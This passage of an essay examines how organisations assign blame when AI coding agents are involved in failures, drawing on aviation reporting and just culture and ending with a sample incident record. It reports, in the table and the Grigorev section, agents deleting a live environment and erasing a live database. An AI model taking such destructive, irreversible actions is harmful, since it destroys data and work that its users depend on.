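On 12 November 2026, an outage took down Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services. It lasted 24 hours, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Microsoft told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that a technical error had caused the outage, not a cyberattack or AI agents (*Microsoft рассказала о причинах сбоя в работе сервисов*, 2026, published the next day).

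Microsoft sells AI agents, so it has a reason to clear them of blame for its November outage. But it also gave a specific explanation, which is more convincing than a bare denial. *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage* (Greenbaum, 2026) summarises this explanation as a dormant networking bug, a traffic overload and failures that spread from one group of servers to the next. Someone who assumed that an AI agent had caused the outage would have searched the agents' logs while the bug remained in the network code.

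Even if the denial is true, an agent could have written the dormant bug months earlier, and Microsoft did not say in its explanation who wrote it. Who wrote it would matter a great deal for a study of defect rates, but it hardly matters for the repair, because limits on traffic and barriers between server groups work the same way in either case.

### Repairs that each explanation suggests

The table lists repairs an organisation would make if it accepted only one explanation. The organisations made some of these repairs, and the others are possibilities.

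| Incident | "A person erred" | "The AI erred" | "The process allowed it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, December | Correct the engineer's permissions | Make Kiro ask before it deletes a live environment | Require a second person for production access |
| Amazon, March | Teach engineers to check advice | Make the tool show the page it relied on, and the page's age | Maintain the wiki; limit how far one mistake can spread |
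| Moonwell | Retrain the contributor and reviewers | Replace the AI tools | Test prices against the market; allow an emergency pause |
| Linux | Tell reviewers to read every deleted line | Tell the model to explain every deletion | Disclose AI use before review |
| Microsoft | Train whoever wrote the bug | None, if Microsoft is right | Limit traffic; isolate server groups |

Amazon called the December outage user error, but it responded by changing its process, making peer review mandatory for production access. That was sensible, and it suggests the company didn't think one person's carelessness explained everything. Amazon's statement doesn't mention any change to Kiro. A company that gives Kiro broad permissions would want to know whether the agent still treats deleting a live environment as an ordinary way to fix it, and calling the outage user error gives Amazon no reason to find out.

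In Moonwell's case, "the AI erred" leaves out more than any other explanation. Rekt counts two earlier price failures, in October and November 2025, which cost $1.7 million and $3.7 million, and doesn't mention AI in connection with either. According to Rekt, a basic price check should have stopped both of these and the February failure. Banning Claude after February would have left Moonwell as exposed as it had been in October. An emergency pause also has drawbacks, because the waiting period protects depositors from hasty or dishonest changes, and anyone who can bypass it becomes a risk.

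Blaming the process can also lead to the wrong fix, usually more approvals. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon in which changes to 335 critical systems need two reviews and written documentation. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The report and the denial can both be true if the rule applies to all engineers, whether or not they use AI. If the same reviewers do the extra reviews, each has twice as many. At the shop, Ravi would have two and a quarter minutes per change instead of four and a half, and two hurried people would look at the loop without either knowing the rule about request keys.

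### Blameless reviews and just culture

An organisation can find the right fix only if the people involved tell it what happened. A blameless review tries to make this safe. The investigators assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask why the action looked sensible at the time. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised the practice among software engineers in 2012. He argued that an engineer who expects punishment will leave out the details that would explain the failure. Google later published its own version of the practice.

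Just culture, which the psychologist James Reason set out in 1997, is an older and less forgiving idea. People can report honest mistakes without punishment, but the organisation makes clear to everyone which conduct is unacceptable. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, later sorted conduct into three kinds, each with its own response. If Omar had meant to type 20 and typed 2, that would be human error, and the shop should make such slips harder to make. If the whole team approved short changes within a minute because nothing had ever gone wrong, that would be at-risk behaviour, which calls for coaching and for removing whatever rewards the habit. If somebody had told Dana the key was missing and she had merged the loop anyway to meet a deadline, that would be reckless, and discipline would be fair.

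The evidence that protection increases reporting is fairly good. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that let air traffic controllers report their own mistakes confidentially and without penalty. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't all be attributed to immunity. In a small 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected well-led teams to make fewer medication errors but found that they recorded more. Her interviews supported her explanation that nurses in those teams were more willing to talk about errors.

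Adopting the vocabulary of just culture isn't enough to remove the fear of blame. Most of the American hospitals Marc Edwards surveyed for a 2018 study said they had adopted just culture, but he found little sign that this had removed the fear. More reports don't guarantee fewer accidents either, because somebody has to act on the reports. The case for blameless reviews in software rests mainly on surveys and companies' experience, so a good experiment would be useful.

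Critics object that blameless reviews let careless people escape accountability. A manager could also abuse the method by calling all his own failures "system problems". These objections are fair if the review has no second stage. Just culture adds one, in which conduct is judged separately against what similar colleagues would have done. That test should apply to both the manager who set the queue and the reviewer who worked through it.

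Vendors are a harder problem because the argument for protection from blame doesn't fit them. Engineers need protection because they hold information they might otherwise keep to themselves. A vendor that hears nothing about a failure has no reason to change its product. If the shop's review ends with "our process should have caught it", the vendor never learns about the missing request key. Reviewers can avoid blaming Dana and still state plainly what the agent did wrong. This is especially difficult at Amazon, which both investigates Kiro's incidents and sells Kiro.

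### Hidden tools and defensive approvals

Suppose the shop announces that whoever approves a faulty change will lose that year's bonus. Ravi can protect himself by refusing every payment change, insisting on a second approver, or attaching the same disclaimer to every approval. Each of these lowers his risk, but none involves testing a slow payment. If he refuses, Dana will look for a colleague who worries less, and payment changes will increasingly go to the least careful reviewer in the shop.

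Admitting AI use may harm Dana's reputation, and punishing AI-related failures more harshly than others gives her a further reason to remove the agent's name. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that kernel developers raised the problem of hidden use in the debate after Levin's talk. Mark Brown worried about people "just silently using this stuff anyway", whatever the rules, and saw a case for encouraging openness. Kees Cook thought a ban would be unenforceable. Hidden use also makes review worse, if the maintainer of Levin's patch is right that he would have read it differently had he known about the AI.

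Disclosing AI use need not be humiliating. Linux Magazine's *AI Fixes Linux Bottlenecks Using “Hideous” Code* reports that a kernel developer named Stoakes used a language model to speed up the kernel's build process. He described much of the code it produced as "hideous" and checked and rewrote a lot of it, and each commit carried an "Assisted-by" tag. The changes did speed up the build, and reviewers knew that a model had helped write the code and how much work a person had put in.

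Blaming only the tool discourages careful review. An unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". If the company then records each resulting failure as "AI error", reviewers have no reason to resume checking the code.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose case Nolan also describes, gave a more useful account of his own failure. He was updating a website with Claude Code when it erased the live database, which held years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had over-relied on the agent and, by letting it make and carry out the changes, had removed checks that should have stopped the deletion. He recovered the data with help from AWS. His account allows for fixes to the laptop's setup, the agent's permissions and his own habits.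 He would have had less reason to publish it if an employer had been ready to punish him.

### What American aviation keeps apart

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the other airline.

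The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then set up a programme for reporting such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the past five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

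The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates aviation accidents to prevent further ones and does not assign legal liability. Federal law bars anyone suing for damages from using the Board's own report as evidence, but courts generally admit the factual findings of individual investigators. Bereaved families can still sue, and the FAA can still act against a pilot.

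The obvious lesson for the shop is to have one group explain the failure and another judge conduct, both using the same facts. Flying has become much safer over those fifty years, but better aircraft and training also contributed, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from keeping the investigations separate.

The compromise has limits even in aviation. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, federal prosecutors charged a maintenance company and three of its employees, so a mechanic who speaks freely to investigators takes some risk. The Board also depends on technical help from manufacturers and airlines that may share the blame. It can only recommend repairs, and newspapers tend to treat its finding of "probable cause" as a verdict.

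Software lacks most of what makes the aviation system work. No independent body collects the logs when a shop charges people twice, and the manager who set Ravi's queue may well lead the review. The law on air accidents doesn't protect the shop's internal report, so a claimant may be able to obtain it in a lawsuit. People take reports to NASA seriously partly because an outsider holds them. A trade association of online shops could collect similar reports about coding agents. If twenty shops reported missing request keys, the vendor could no longer treat each case as a local mistake.

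### A record for the double charge

An incident record can support both learning and accountability if it separates facts, repairs and judgements of conduct. The example below assumes that Ravi had the overloaded morning and that Omar had read that retries were safe. It uses job titles for past actions, since readers in other teams can learn from them without knowing the names, and it names the person who has to finish each repair. Mei is the shop's head of engineering.

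| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Harm | From 5 to 6 October 2026, the shop charged 212 shoppers twice when payments took longer than two seconds. It refunded them all by 9 October. |
| Defect | Commit 9be3d150, 14 September. At a developer's request, a coding agent wrote a payment retry without a request key. Every version since then needs the fix. |
| Trigger | Commit e7714fa0, 5 October. A second developer cut the timeout from 30 seconds to 2 after reading in a commit message that retries were safe. |
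| Checks that missed it | The agent's tests used a stand-in with no customer accounts. The reviewer had forty changes to approve that morning, and the pull request didn't link to the payment service's manual. |
| Explanation rejected | "The new timeout was the only cause." With the old timeout restored, a test payment that took 31 seconds still went through twice. |
| Not known | Whether a careful reviewer would have noticed. Ten developers who haven't heard about the incident will review the original change by 30 October. |
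| Repairs | Dana: send a key with every payment (done 8 October) and test a payment that succeeds after the timeout (16 October). Omar: raise an alert when one order has two charges (23 October). Mei: limit the review queue and send payment changes to a specialist (30 October). |
| Vendor | Mei sent the vendor the prompt and the faulty loop on 9 October, and asked whether it tests its agent for missing request keys. |
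| Who answers | Dana explains the request and the merge to Mei. Mei explains the review queue to the directors. The shop answers to its customers. |
| Evidence | Dana saved the agent's transcript on 8 October, six days before its automatic deletion. The shop keeps it with the pull request and logs until the period for card disputes and legal claims has ended. |
| Conduct | A manager from another department decides whether anyone was reckless, including Mei. That manager receives the facts above but no notes of what people said in the review. |
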